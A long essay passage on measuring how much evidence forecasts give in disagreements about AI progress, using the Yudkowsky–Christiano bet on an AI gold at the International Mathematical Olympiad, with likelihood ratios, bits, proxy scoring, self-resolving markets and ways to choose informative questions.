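| 33% and 67% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 13 |
| 10% and 40% | 2.00 | 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.45 | 10 to 13 |
| 10% and 90% | 3.17 | 3.17 | 2.54 | 2 |

Where the table gives a range, the figure depends on which forecaster is right. The IMO bet needs 87 repetitions if Yudkowsky is right and 106 if Christiano is. The two men spent hours finding one bet, so they could not realistically have found a hundred.

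If two forecasters give probabilities of 33% and 67%, a yes is worth one bit, the same as in the IMO bet, but the expected information is about seven or eight times as high. Christiano had this comparison in mind when he asked Yudkowsky for a higher number. He thought Yudkowsky would want a win to count for more than it would between people at 33% and 67%, but it counts for exactly the same. The difference is that at 33% and 67%, a no would have counted a full bit against Yudkowsky.

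If two forecasts *p* and *q* are fairly close together, with midpoint *m*, the expected information from a question is about 0.72(*p* − *q*)²/(*m*(1 − *m*)) bits. Because the gap is squared, halving it makes each question about a quarter as informative, so the two people need about four times as many questions. Dividing by *m*(1 − *m*) means that a gap of a given size gives more information near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so the eight points between 8% and 16% give more than the ten points between 50% and 60%.

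These are averages, and a real series of bets could go quite differently. Suppose Christiano gives 8% and Yudkowsky gives 16% on each of 87 bets, and 16% is the correct probability every time. The results favor Yudkowsky by at least 20 to 1 if at least 14 of the events happen, which has a chance of about 54%. If ten or fewer happen, which has a chance of about 16%, the results favor Christiano, even though his probability was wrong on every bet.

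### Watching the score as it comes in

People who follow a series of bets will check the running total after every result and might declare a winner at a favorable moment. With many statistical tests, repeated checking makes a false result more likely. The likelihood ratio limits this risk. If Christiano's probabilities are all right, the ratio in Yudkowsky's favor has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 to 1, however long they keep betting. A reader can therefore set a 20-to-1 threshold in advance and stop as soon as either forecaster reaches it.

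That guarantee assumes that one forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, which is rarely true. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, drop the assumption and estimate the average difference between two forecasters' scores. After every question, they calculate a range for this difference. There is a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true values, so a reader may stop at any point. The classic test, published by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano in 1995, requires the number of forecasts to be fixed beforehand. A more recent one by Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel allows early stopping but tests whether one forecaster is better at every point, which hardly anyone would believe of two unrelated people. Choe and Ramdas applied their method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, using Brier scores to compare the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas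 betting odds. The odds were better, but the range stayed entirely in their favor only after about 10,000 games. The two forecasts did differ, by 3 to 12 percentage points in the seven games of the 2019 World Series. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) builds on the same method and applies it to forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts. Both fields constantly produce new results, but two people arguing about AI may share only a dozen questions. With so few, these tests will usually find no clear difference.

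### Why medians exaggerate a disagreement

People often summarize a forecast of AGI by its median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Two medians can be decades apart while the forecasts behind them overlap so much that events may not decisively favor either one. Suppose one person's median is 2040 and another's is 2060. Asked for the chance of AGI before 2036, they might say 40% and 10%. If AGI arrives before then, the result favors the first person by 4 to 1, or two bits of evidence. If it doesn't, the result favors the second by only 1.5 to 1, or 0.58 bit, after years of waiting.

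A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, shows how wide these distributions can be. Her 2020 report estimated when it would become affordable to train an AI system with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. It gave a 10% chance by 2032, 50% by 2053, and 78% by 2100. People who remember only the median tend to think that the report ruled out anything much sooner. One participant in a LessWrong discussion compared this to treating life expectancy as a predicted date of death. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live until about 2020, but about one in twenty such women had died by 2005.

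In the same 2025 discussion, a friend of Cotra's, who admitted to being biased, objected that her critics were claiming too much credit relative to her. The friend recalled that Cotra had given AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2036, and guessed that about 10 percentage points of this fell between 2025 and 2036. Some people who expected AGI sooner might have given that period 40%. If AGI arrives in that period, they will have outperformed her by a couple of bits, which the friend called better but not massively so. If AGI doesn't arrive before 2036, she will come out slightly ahead.

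The friend also pointed out that some people with short timelines had expected AGI by now. The probability they gave to years that have passed can no longer improve their score. Someone who gave 55% to AGI before 2036, but put 25 points of that on the years before 2025, has 30 points left for 2025 through 2035. If AGI arrives in that period, that person scores 1.6 bits more than Cotra's 10% would, which is a smaller gain than that of the person who gave the period 40%.

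Differences in medians still matter. A government that expects AGI in 2040 may need to act sooner than one that expects it in 2060. But when someone claims that events have vindicated them over a rival, the relevant figures are the probabilities each gave to what has happened so far.

### From the forecaster to the view

Christiano originally explained the one bit using a mixture of experts, a way of combining forecasts by giving each forecaster a weight. If he and Yudkowsky start with equal weights, their combined forecast of an AI gold is 12%. After the result, the method multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky ends up with twice Christiano's weight if an AI wins gold, and Christiano ends up with 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if none does. The new weights then apply to later questions. If Yudkowsky had won and next gave some event 60% while Christiano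 gave it 30%, the combined forecast would be 50%, instead of 45% with equal weights.

Betting money can produce the same ratios. Under the Kelly rule, bettors choose the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. Suppose Yudkowsky and Christiano each start with $1,000, follow this rule and bet at a price of 12%. If the answer is yes, Yudkowsky ends up with $1,333 and Christiano with $667. If it is no, Christiano ends up with $1,045 and Yudkowsky with $955. Over a long series of bets, the better forecaster ends up with most of the money, and a bettor who always follows the rule can't lose everything on one outcome unless they gave it a probability of zero.

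A commenter on the post called the 2-to-1 update "far too strong", given how little effort either man seemed to have put into the question. The commenter proposed ratios of 1.05 for a yes and 1.005 for a no, and would have been more impressed by a gold in 2022 than by one in 2025. Christiano largely agreed and gave three reasons for updating less. The bet overlapped with other evidence about the two of them, and neither had especially careful views on the subject. The bet also reflected only a few hours of thought by each man, while readers wanted to know whose view of AI was right. He moved the explanation to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

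The 2-to-1 ratio is correct for the two stated numbers, but Christiano conceded that those numbers were a poor measure of the views behind them. An 8% forecast of an IMO gold depends on how AI will progress, but also on which problems the organizers choose, what score earns a medal, whether any company enters, and how well the forecaster remembers the contest. Christiano doubled his estimate in 2021 without changing his view of AI.

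A simple model shows how quickly this weakens the evidence. Suppose only a fifth of each stated probability reflects the person's view, and the rest reflects considerations that give a probability of 12% under both views. The probability of a gold is then 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 12% = 12.8% under Yudkowsky's view and 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 12% = 11.2% under Christiano's. The likelihood ratio for a yes falls from 2 to 1.14, or from one bit to 0.19 bit. After a yes, a reader who started undecided between the two views would move to 53% in favor of Yudkowsky's, instead of 67%. For a no, the ratio in favor of Christiano's view falls from 1.10 to 1.02.

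The effect on a long series of bets is worse, because how much each bet shows depends on the square of the gap. Cutting the gap to a fifth makes each bet about a twenty-fifth as informative, so reaching 20 to 1 would take about 2,400 to 2,500 bets like this one. The fifth is an assumption, and readers can put in their own figure. The commenter's ratios of 1.05 and 1.005 correspond to a share between 5% and 7%. That seems low to me for a question about AI capabilities four years ahead, but I also can't see how anyone could defend a share close to 100%.

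### The result of July 2025

The 2025 contest took place on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental language model had reached a gold-medal score. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the conditions: two sessions of 4.5 hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. Two days later Google announced an official gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. According to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the Manifold question resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", so Yudkowsky won his bit.

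Christiano wrote in 2022 what he would conclude from this result, which makes it harder for either side to reinterpret the result afterwards. He said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. The medal would also be some evidence for Yudkowsky's belief that the future is hard to predict, because Christiano thought he knew enough to justify being surprised by a gold.

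These updates can also be converted into bits. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which is exactly one bit. Going from 30% to 50% takes 1.2 bits. A forecaster who plans to move up after a yes must also plan to move down after a no, or the present probability is too low. With an 8% chance of gold, Christiano's figures imply that a no should have lowered his 25% to about 23.7% and his 30% to about 28.3%. He didn't list those changes, perhaps because they are so small.

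His list of things the bet would not test was longer, and it covered most of the original disagreement. He said the result would have little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It would provide little evidence about extending trends, because there was hardly any trend to extend, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem proving. It also would not show whether investors put a lot of money into economically important uses of AI before any takeoff, since proving theorems earns little.

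That list doesn't fit well with a jump from 30% to 50% on hard takeoff. Christiano's reason for the jump was that a gold would suggest takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on slow, smooth improvement in machine learning. But he thought the main danger to his forecast was a specialized theorem prover getting lucky in a year when four problems were enough. OpenAI said its result came from general methods, not a narrow system for the task. If so, the gold is weaker evidence for a hard takeoff than the one he had imagined, though it may be stronger evidence that powerful AI will come soon.

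Shortly before the contest, Christiano wrote that a wish to stay consistent had probably kept his final figure too low, but that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. The second admission is useful because it covers four years of results rather than only one medal.

### Whether the medal taught anything

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal provided little evidence of new AI capabilities. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is very easy for an Olympiad problem and 50 is "brutal". The systems solved the five problems rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and failed the one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other contest had included five problems rated 25 or lower.

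AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. In May 2025 Google announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's US olympiad, and in 2024 its specialized system AlphaProof had solved an IMO problem rated 40. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medal mostly reflected an advance in reliability, since the systems had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs. The contest had no problem of intermediate difficulty to show how much more the systems could do.

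This doesn't contradict awarding Yudkowsky one bit, because the two calculations start from different dates. Epoch AI asks what an observer who knew the state of AI in June 2025 learned in July. The bet was about which forecast from early 2022 was better, and some of the evidence on that was available before the contest began. For example, Google's systems had solved four problems from the 2024 IMO.

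Epoch AI's ratings show how much luck the bet involved. A typical contest has two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had one. With a second, the same systems might have solved four problems, which would have been enough for gold in only three of the previous ten years. If they had missed gold, Christiano would have received 0.13 bit, although AI would have been just as capable. Epoch AI had warned before the contest that medals are a "fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends on how hard the problems are for people, and AI systems struggle with different problems.

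### The separate claim about the hardest problem

Christiano had seen this weakness in 2022. He thought the claim closest to his actual belief was that the hardest Olympiad problems would remain out of reach, and he gave a 4% chance that, in at least one of the four contests, an AI built beforehand would solve the hardest problem. He would have preferred to pick that problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging). In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

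The second exception decided the outcome in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which very few human contestants did. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. AlphaProof also took several days on the contest, far beyond the time limit. A reader who remembered only that Christiano had bet against AI solving "the hardest problem" could easily have thought he had lost.

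The exception seems fair, because it did what Christiano intended. He had worried that mechanical methods would solve some problems that are very hard for people. Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's proof of problem 6 as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis, unlike the solutions people find. In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 6. Neither OpenAI's system nor Google's solved it, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance didn't happen.

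Christiano gets no bits for this because Yudkowsky never gave an opposing number. If Yudkowsky had said 10%, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.96/0.90) = 0.09 bit from the result, less than a tenth of what he lost on the gold medal. The result still affects how much he should change his mind, because he had said in advance that if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less.

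The rule still had flaws. A commenter pointed out that problem 3 in 2005, an inequality in three variables, had a one-line proof for a computer with the right tool. Christiano replied that there might be a 10% chance of such a problem appearing in the hardest slot in one of the four years, and a 50% chance of an AI solving it after a serious effort. Multiplied together, those two figures alone give 5%, more than the 4% he had stated as his overall probability.

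Epoch AI had a similar problem with its own forecast. Before the 2025 contest, it gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, the slots that organizers normally reserve for the hardest problems. Both companies' models then solved problem 3, which Chen rated at only 25. As worded, the forecast missed badly, although Epoch AI saw nothing creative in the proofs. Christiano considered an alternative for his own claim that would have avoided relying on the slots. Someone who hadn't seen the AI systems' results would say which problem looked hardest for a machine.

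## Earning credit before the main question is settled

The Olympiad bet took almost three and a half years to settle. In July 2024, a year before the end, Google's AI systems reached silver-medal standard, and the prediction market then put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 at 69%. Although the winner was still unknown, readers could use that probability to calculate how much credit each man should expect.

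The calculation treats the aggregate forecast, which is the combined probability of many forecasters, as if it were the true probability. Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit from a yes and lose 0.13 bit from a no, so his expected credit was

0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13 = 0.65 bit.

In general, if the aggregate is *r*, a forecaster who said *p* has an expected credit over one who said *q* of

*r* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

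This is the formula for expected information, with the crowd's probability in place of the forecaster's own. The result can be negative, because the crowd may favor the other person.

Yudkowsky was ahead at any price above 11.6%, so the market could have been far too high and he would still have been ahead, though by less than it implied. If the right price had been 40%, his credit would have been 0.32 bits. For a comparison using Brier scores, the squared gap between each forecast and 69% is 0.37 for Christiano and 0.28 for Yudkowsky. If 69% was right, the difference of 0.09 is also the expected difference between their final Brier scores.

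When AI systems won gold in 2025, Yudkowsky's credit rose from 0.65 bits to 1 bit, so the last year added only 0.35 bits. The final figure includes the earlier one, so adding them would count the same evidence twice.

### Scoring people by their distance from a crowd

The 69% came more than two years after the forecasts it was used to judge, when people knew much more about AI and mathematics. Researchers have also tested the less obvious idea of scoring people against a crowd's view at the time of their forecasts.

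*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) works out when it is fair to score forecasts against a proxy, a stand-in for the outcome. Each forecast is scored by its squared distance from the proxy. Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting honestly if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average. A crowd forecast used as the proxy can be too high on some questions and too low on others, as long as the errors average out.

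The researchers tested the rule on data from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied forecasts of world events to US intelligence agencies. The data covered 426 forecasters and 98 questions from 2013 and 2014. They used only forecasts made in the first week of each question. For the proxy, they moved the average forecast *y* away from 50% with the formula *y*²/(*y*² + (1 − *y*)²), which turns 70% into 84%.

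Moving the average makes sense because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time, and two people each flip it once in private. If both see heads, each will give the next flip a 68% chance of heads. The average of their forecasts is therefore 68%, but someone who knew about both flips would say 76%.

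The researchers then took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they used the outcomes of 30 questions to pick the better forecaster, then checked how often the same person had the better score on a separate set of questions. They also corrected for the fact that 30 outcomes sometimes favor the wrong person. They estimate that the better forecaster can be identified 82% of the time from the outcomes of 30 questions, and 73% of the time from the crowd's forecasts on 30 questions, before any outcomes are known.

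With four questions or fewer, the crowd's forecasts were slightly more useful than the outcomes. An outcome is always 0 or 1, so on a single question it favors whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, while the crowd's forecast usually lies somewhere in between. In 71% of cases, the crowd's forecasts also correctly predicted who would come out ahead on the questions being scored, as often as the outcomes of 30 other questions did.

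These results depend on knowing how far to adjust the crowd's average, which researchers learned from settled questions in earlier years of the same tournament. Nobody has such a history for AGI. The adjustment can matter a lot. The same formula would raise the Olympiad market's 69% to 83% and change Yudkowsky's credit to 0.81 bit. But it was designed for averages of individual forecasts, and a market price may not need it. Two people who plan to score each other this way should therefore choose the aggregate, and any adjustment to it, before they see how it moves.

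Some methods try to correct for bias in the crowd. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes surrogate scoring rules, which turn the crowd's forecasts into a rough yes-or-no answer, estimate how often such answers are wrong, and adjust the scores to compensate. Estimating the error rate requires data from many questions, which two people arguing about AI will rarely have.

Much of the interest in crowd-based scores comes from organizations that need to find good forecasters quickly. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a tournament that wants reliable scores may need to ask more than 100 questions and wait months for the answers. The chapter compares other ways to spot skill when a tournament lacks the time or its questions will not settle for years. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu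 and Ho, 2021) explains that the wait is hard to avoid because the best predictor of accuracy is past accuracy, which can't be measured until some of a forecaster's questions settle. Intelligence and a habit of revising forecasts in small steps also go with accuracy, but they predict it less well.

Closeness to the crowd's forecasts seems to be a reasonable substitute. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups chosen this way, or even single forecasters, later forecast about as accurately as much larger crowds. But this method only finds people who match a good crowd. Someone who sees what the crowd has missed, as Yudkowsky claims to do, would score poorly until the crowd changed its mind.

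### Paying people to predict other forecasts

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into separate groups and score each person by how close their forecast is to another group's median. If I expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, my best guess about their answer is also my best guess about the truth.

The obvious problem is that people can agree without doing any research. If the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, everyone could say zero and collect the full prize. To rule this out, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one participant will do the research whatever the others do, that the others know this, and that everyone expects people who do the research to reach the same answer. The last assumption is doubtful for AI, since Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought about the subject for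 years and still disagreed.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, that would be known by the end of the month. They told one group that Brier scores would decide who won a prize. They told a second group that the prize would depend on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments. They told a third group that winners would be drawn at random. The first two groups did about equally well on the main measure, and both did better than the third. On another measure, which used five points from each person's range instead of only the median, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

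So the method motivated ordinary participants about as well as a prize for real accuracy did, at least when they were predicting a panel with a good record. The researchers then used it on questions that nobody can ever settle. They had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under various policies, most of which the government never adopted.

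Private information is a problem because a person scores best by ignoring anything the other group does not know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams will not help with an AI company's unpublished results. An employee who has seen those results, and doubts that the other team has, would still do best to ignore them.

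*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay forecasters without a known outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state a probability. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the final forecast is used in place of the outcome, and most earlier forecasters are paid according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs.

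The reward follows the formula for expected credit given above. If Christiano had said 8%, Yudkowsky had then said 16%, and the market had ended at 69%, Yudkowsky would have earned 0.65 bits.

The last few forecasters get a flat fee because they could otherwise gain by exaggerating. Someone who claims to be surer than they are may make the next person surer too, and two confident forecasts that roughly agree earn more than two hesitant ones. The effect fades when many others forecast afterwards, if each has separate information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster then does best by being honest if everyone else is honest.

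The proof assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs, update them rationally, and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. People who forecast AI often start from very different views and mostly read the same announcements, so the assumptions of shared starting beliefs and independent evidence don't hold. Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested the market on real people and list such a test as the most important next step.

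*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is skeptical that self-resolving markets would work. It compares a market with no outcome to a financial bubble, since the price depends only on what traders expect other traders to think. It also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices, and the market turned out to be right about 75% of the replications. This isn't evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders believed they were in an ordinary market.

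A contest in July 2025 was going to settle the Olympiad market, so a trader who thought its 69% price was wrong could profit by betting accordingly and waiting for the result. Traders have much less reason to correct a mistaken price on a question about AGI in 2050, because they would have to wait decades and people may still be arguing about the criteria then.

### Who gets credit when Metaculus moves

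In 2022 Yudkowsky informally claimed credit of this kind. In April, the median date on the Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" moved about five years closer. Yudkowsky said publicly that the news behind the change had not shifted his own views at all, and wondered whether Metaculus forecasters would give a saner answer if asked to predict their own forecast three years later. In May, DeepMind published Gato, a single system that could hold a conversation and play video games, and the median moved closer by about the same amount. When Jotto999 wrote the essay on forecasting records that year, Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had made a "successful advance prediction", though "something of a meta one".

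Jotto999 answered that nobody knew what Yudkowsky's own distribution was, only that the median had moved in his direction. Another critic pointed out that if the median had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A third said the prediction was too easy because long-range medians change so much. This critic gave an 80% chance that the median would move another five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and thought large moves in the other direction were likely too.

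The missing distribution is the most serious of these problems, because a crowd can move towards someone who still deserves to lose credit. Suppose the crowd's probability of AGI before 2050 rises from 48% to 70%. Measured against the old crowd forecast, someone who had said 70% all along now has an expected credit of 0.14 bit, and someone who had said 80% has 0.10 bit. Someone who had said 95% has an expected loss of 0.32 bit, even though the crowd moved towards them. Anyone who had said more than about 87% has an expected loss. Yudkowsky had said only that his median was well before 2050, which is compatible with all three probabilities.

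The crowd may also have changed its forecast for reasons that have little to do with the disagreement. One forecaster on the weakly general AI question explained that their main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one system that handled both language and games, as the question required. Gato handled both, so they moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026. A forecaster could make that change without becoming more impressed by AI. Others thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined methods that researchers had already published.

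Yudkowsky accused Metaculus of moving in a direction that people could have predicted. His complaint contains a fair test, because a well-made probability for a fixed date should not move predictably. The possible rises and falls have to balance, as with Christiano's planned updates on the Olympiad result, so someone who expects to say 40% next year should not be saying 30% today. A forecast of 30% may still move a long way. It could have a one in three chance of rising to 60% and a two in three chance of falling to 15%, which averages to 30%. Srinivasan and colleagues use the same property in their proof that an honest forecaster whose successor believes them expects the successor's probability to equal their own, on average.

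Anyone who thinks the crowd updates too slowly can make a forecast that others can score, such as "there is a 70% chance that the Metaculus probability of AGI by 2040, now 30%, will be above 40% in two years". This also lets people with different views of the distant future test them much sooner. A single success would show little, but if a crowd's fixed-date probabilities keep moving in the same direction over many unrelated questions, something is wrong with how it forecasts.

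### Why median dates slip

That test does not work on a median arrival date, which tends to move later just because time passes. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, so the median is 6.6 years away. After a year without AGI, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the median date has moved a year later even though nobody has learned anything surprising.

Probabilities for a fixed date account for this correctly. In the same example, the chance of AGI by a date ten years away starts at 65%. There is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in the first year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it does not, which would lower it to 61%. The average is still 65%. The median appears to drift because people only ask for it while AGI has not arrived.

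When the yearly chance that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived earlier, changes over time, the median arrival date slips at a rate equal to the chance now divided by the chance at the median date. If forecasters think this chance is half as high this year as in the median year, they should expect the median to slip by about six months for each year that passes without AGI.

The passage of time alone can explain most of the change in Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI. In August 2025 the median was April 2027, about 20 months away. On 26 July 2026 it was 23 August 2028, about 25 months away, so the date had moved 16 months later in 11 months. If the chance of arrival is constant, the median moves one month later for every month that passes without arrival, which explains 11 of the 16 months. The other five could come from disappointing news, a change in who was forecasting,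 or renewed doubt that anyone will run the tests the question requires.

We can also convert the medians into probabilities for a fixed date. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 50% chance of weakly general AI by April 2027. With a constant chance of arrival, 11 months without it should have reduced this to about 27%, and the July 2026 median implies about 22%. So most of the fall came from time passing. Someone who had said 20% in August 2025 would have an expected credit of 0.24 bit over the crowd. They would deserve it, because a year without weakly general AI is evidence against people who expected it soon. But they should not cite the median's full 16-month delay as proof that AI is slowing down.

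### When early credit misleads

Early credit is only as reliable as the crowd forecast used to award it. Legg's 2028 forecast would at first have looked very poor if scored against the views of the many people who expected human-level AI much later. Crowds also react to news before they understand it. After Google announced its silver-medal result in 2024, some readers thought the company had given its system part of the answer, because the formal version of problem 6 contained the number the system was supposed to find. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who had assessed the solutions, explained that the system had produced several hundred guesses and narrowed them down itself. A price averaged over a few weeks would be less affected by such confusion than the price on the day of the news.

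A famous forecaster can also move the crowd by persuasion alone. Suppose one person says 20%, another says 60%, and the crowd says 35%. The second person is slightly behind, with an expected credit of −0.10 bit. If their followers join the market and push the crowd's forecast to 45% without any new evidence, the second person's expected credit rises to 0.16 bit. Members of a crowd also copy each other. The forecaster who moved to 2026 after Gato said that they tended to defer somewhat to the Metaculus community. It is safer to use an aggregate from people who have not seen the forecasts they are judging, though this is hard to arrange when the forecasters are well known.

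Even when a crowd's forecast has none of these faults, events will often go against it. If 69% was the correct probability in July 2024, there was a 31% chance that no AI would win gold and that Yudkowsky's 0.65 bit would become −0.13. People who publish early credit should therefore list the possible final scores beside it and correct the figure when the question settles.

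## Choosing questions on which two views differ

Comparing two people's scores can test their views of AI only if those views lead them to give different probabilities for the same questions. In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano spent several days looking for such questions on Discord, with help from Cotra and a few other researchers. They considered more than twenty events and quantities, from translation quality to programmers' wages, but the search led only to the IMO bet.

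They had trouble partly because they searched in conversation, one idea at a time, and often guessed at each other's forecasts. A more orderly search would have shown sooner where they disagreed.

### A procedure for two people

1. Each person writes down what their own view makes likely and unlikely over the next few years, and what the other person's view seems to make likely, without seeing the other's list.
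2. They turn the entries into questions with dates and resolution criteria. Each then gives a probability for every question on the combined list, again without seeing the other's answers.
3. They rank the questions by expected information.
4. For each question near the top, both say what probability they would give if they came to accept the other's view but learned nothing else. They drop the question if the answer hardly changes.
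5. They keep the remaining questions as a portfolio, and favor questions that depend on different causes.

People should hide their answers from each other at first, because a number is hard to forget. In 2021 Christiano estimated how far a product's price would fall if its makers needed half as many workers. Yudkowsky wished he had given his own figure first, because he could not forget Christiano's. They then began to hide numbers behind Discord's spoiler tags, and Cotra read the hidden messages and told them when to look.

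The expected information from a question depends on whose probability is right. If one person says 5% and the other says 0.1%, the question yields 0.21 bit on average if the 5% is right, but only 0.07 bit if the 0.1% is. Ranking questions by the lower figure avoids filling the list with ones that can yield much information only if one particular person is right.

The fourth step removes questions that would mostly test who knows more. Suppose Ann gives an event 70% and Bob gives it 30%. The question would provide 0.49 bit of evidence on average for comparing them as forecasters. But Ann says she would still give 65% if she accepted Bob's view of AI, because she knows that a company has already built the system the question asks about. By her account, the question would therefore provide less than 0.01 bit for comparing their views. Ann should tell Bob what she knows, and both should forecast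 again. If the gap closes, their views of AI explained little of it.

The questions at the top of the ranking are also worth rechecking, because careless answers create large gaps. Someone who misreads a deadline or has never looked at the benchmark may differ from the other person by forty points for reasons unrelated to their views on AI progress. Christiano's hasty first estimate for the IMO is an example.

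### Why the 2021 search kept failing

Both men forecast the near future by extending trends. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to surpassing every human at it, as Go had taken less time than chess. Christiano was happy to bet on this, and offered to estimate how long AI would take to improve from the level of a typical high school student to that of an IMO medalist. Yudkowsky predicted that in the negotiation someone would collect the past data, Christiano would extend the trend, and Yudkowsky would have to object that the trend was his and Christiano couldn't use it.

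To get around this, he suggested forecasting from only two past values, such as those for 2010 and 2011, without looking at the rest of the graph, so that both men would have to rely on their general views. He saw that this would work only in fields neither of them knew well, and they never tried it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also cared about different quantities, which Cotra explained with the history of flight. Christiano expected smooth progress in whatever large numbers of people were trying to improve, such as the cost of carrying a passenger one mile, and the Wright brothers' first flight made almost no difference to that. Yudkowsky cared that a machine had flown when no earlier machine had. Both accounts fit the same history, so each man could see a new invention as confirming his own view. Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on world output until the very end, so he learned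 little from growth figures. Christiano would learn little from the proof of a famous theorem, because nobody would earn much from it.

Yudkowsky expected many benchmarks to stay on trend even if he was right, which made them less useful for bets than they seemed. Once a benchmark is well known, researchers work to raise the score, which can keep rising after it stops reflecting the ability it was meant to measure. He thought people's impressions of a system's intelligence would be harder to fool, but also much harder to measure and bet on. Two people who disagree could hire judges to compare old and new systems on unpublished tasks without knowing which is which, but that takes money and planning.

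Some questions could only produce evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said that if Tesla were getting ready to build a factory that could copy itself, the world would clearly be developing as Christiano expected. But Christiano didn't claim that this would happen by any particular year, so its absence in 2025 or 2030 couldn't count against him. Yudkowsky's most distinctive forecast was even less useful as a test, because everyone would be dead by the time it came true.

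With a deadline, such an event provides evidence whether or not it happens, although usually much more in one case than in the other. Suppose Christiano gives the factory a 10% chance by 2030 and Yudkowsky gives it 0.5%. If it happens, Christiano gains 4.3 bits, and if it doesn't, Yudkowsky gains 0.14 bit. The deadline also brings in a separate disagreement about when AI will arrive. Someone might give a low probability because they expect AI to arrive abruptly, or because they expect it to arrive late.

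Yudkowsky's defenders say that his view is about where AI will end up, and that the route is much harder to predict. Physics could likewise show that people would one day send a probe to the Moon without showing what rockets could do in five years. A critic replied that a view with no distinctive consequences for the near future does not constrain what its holder expects to see. But the belief that the route is unpredictable can be tested, because if it is true, forecasters who think they can predict the route should be wrong more often than they expect.

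To test this, Christiano could publish a range for each of thirty quantities and give each range an 80% chance of containing the result. Yudkowsky would only need to say what share of the ranges he expects to hold, without forecasting any individual quantity. If he says 60%, each range would provide between 0.13 and 0.15 bit of evidence on average, and about 30 independent ranges would be enough to favor one man by 20 to 1. They came close to this in 2021. Yudkowsky said he might bet on a portfolio of trends breaking upward if Christiano offered a low enough price, and Christiano said they would have a bet as soon as somebody found a way to count the breaks, but nobody did.

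### The candidates five years later

The table shows the candidates that got furthest, with whatever each man was willing to say about them at the time.

| Candidate | Christiano in 2021 | Yudkowsky in 2021 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine proves the Riemann Hypothesis before world output grows 7% a year | 33% | 40% to 65% that the proof comes before the world ends | Neither has happened |
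| One innovation is worth more than four times the computing power | "Very surprising" within a few years | Expects more gains this large | Unclear, since companies publish little data |
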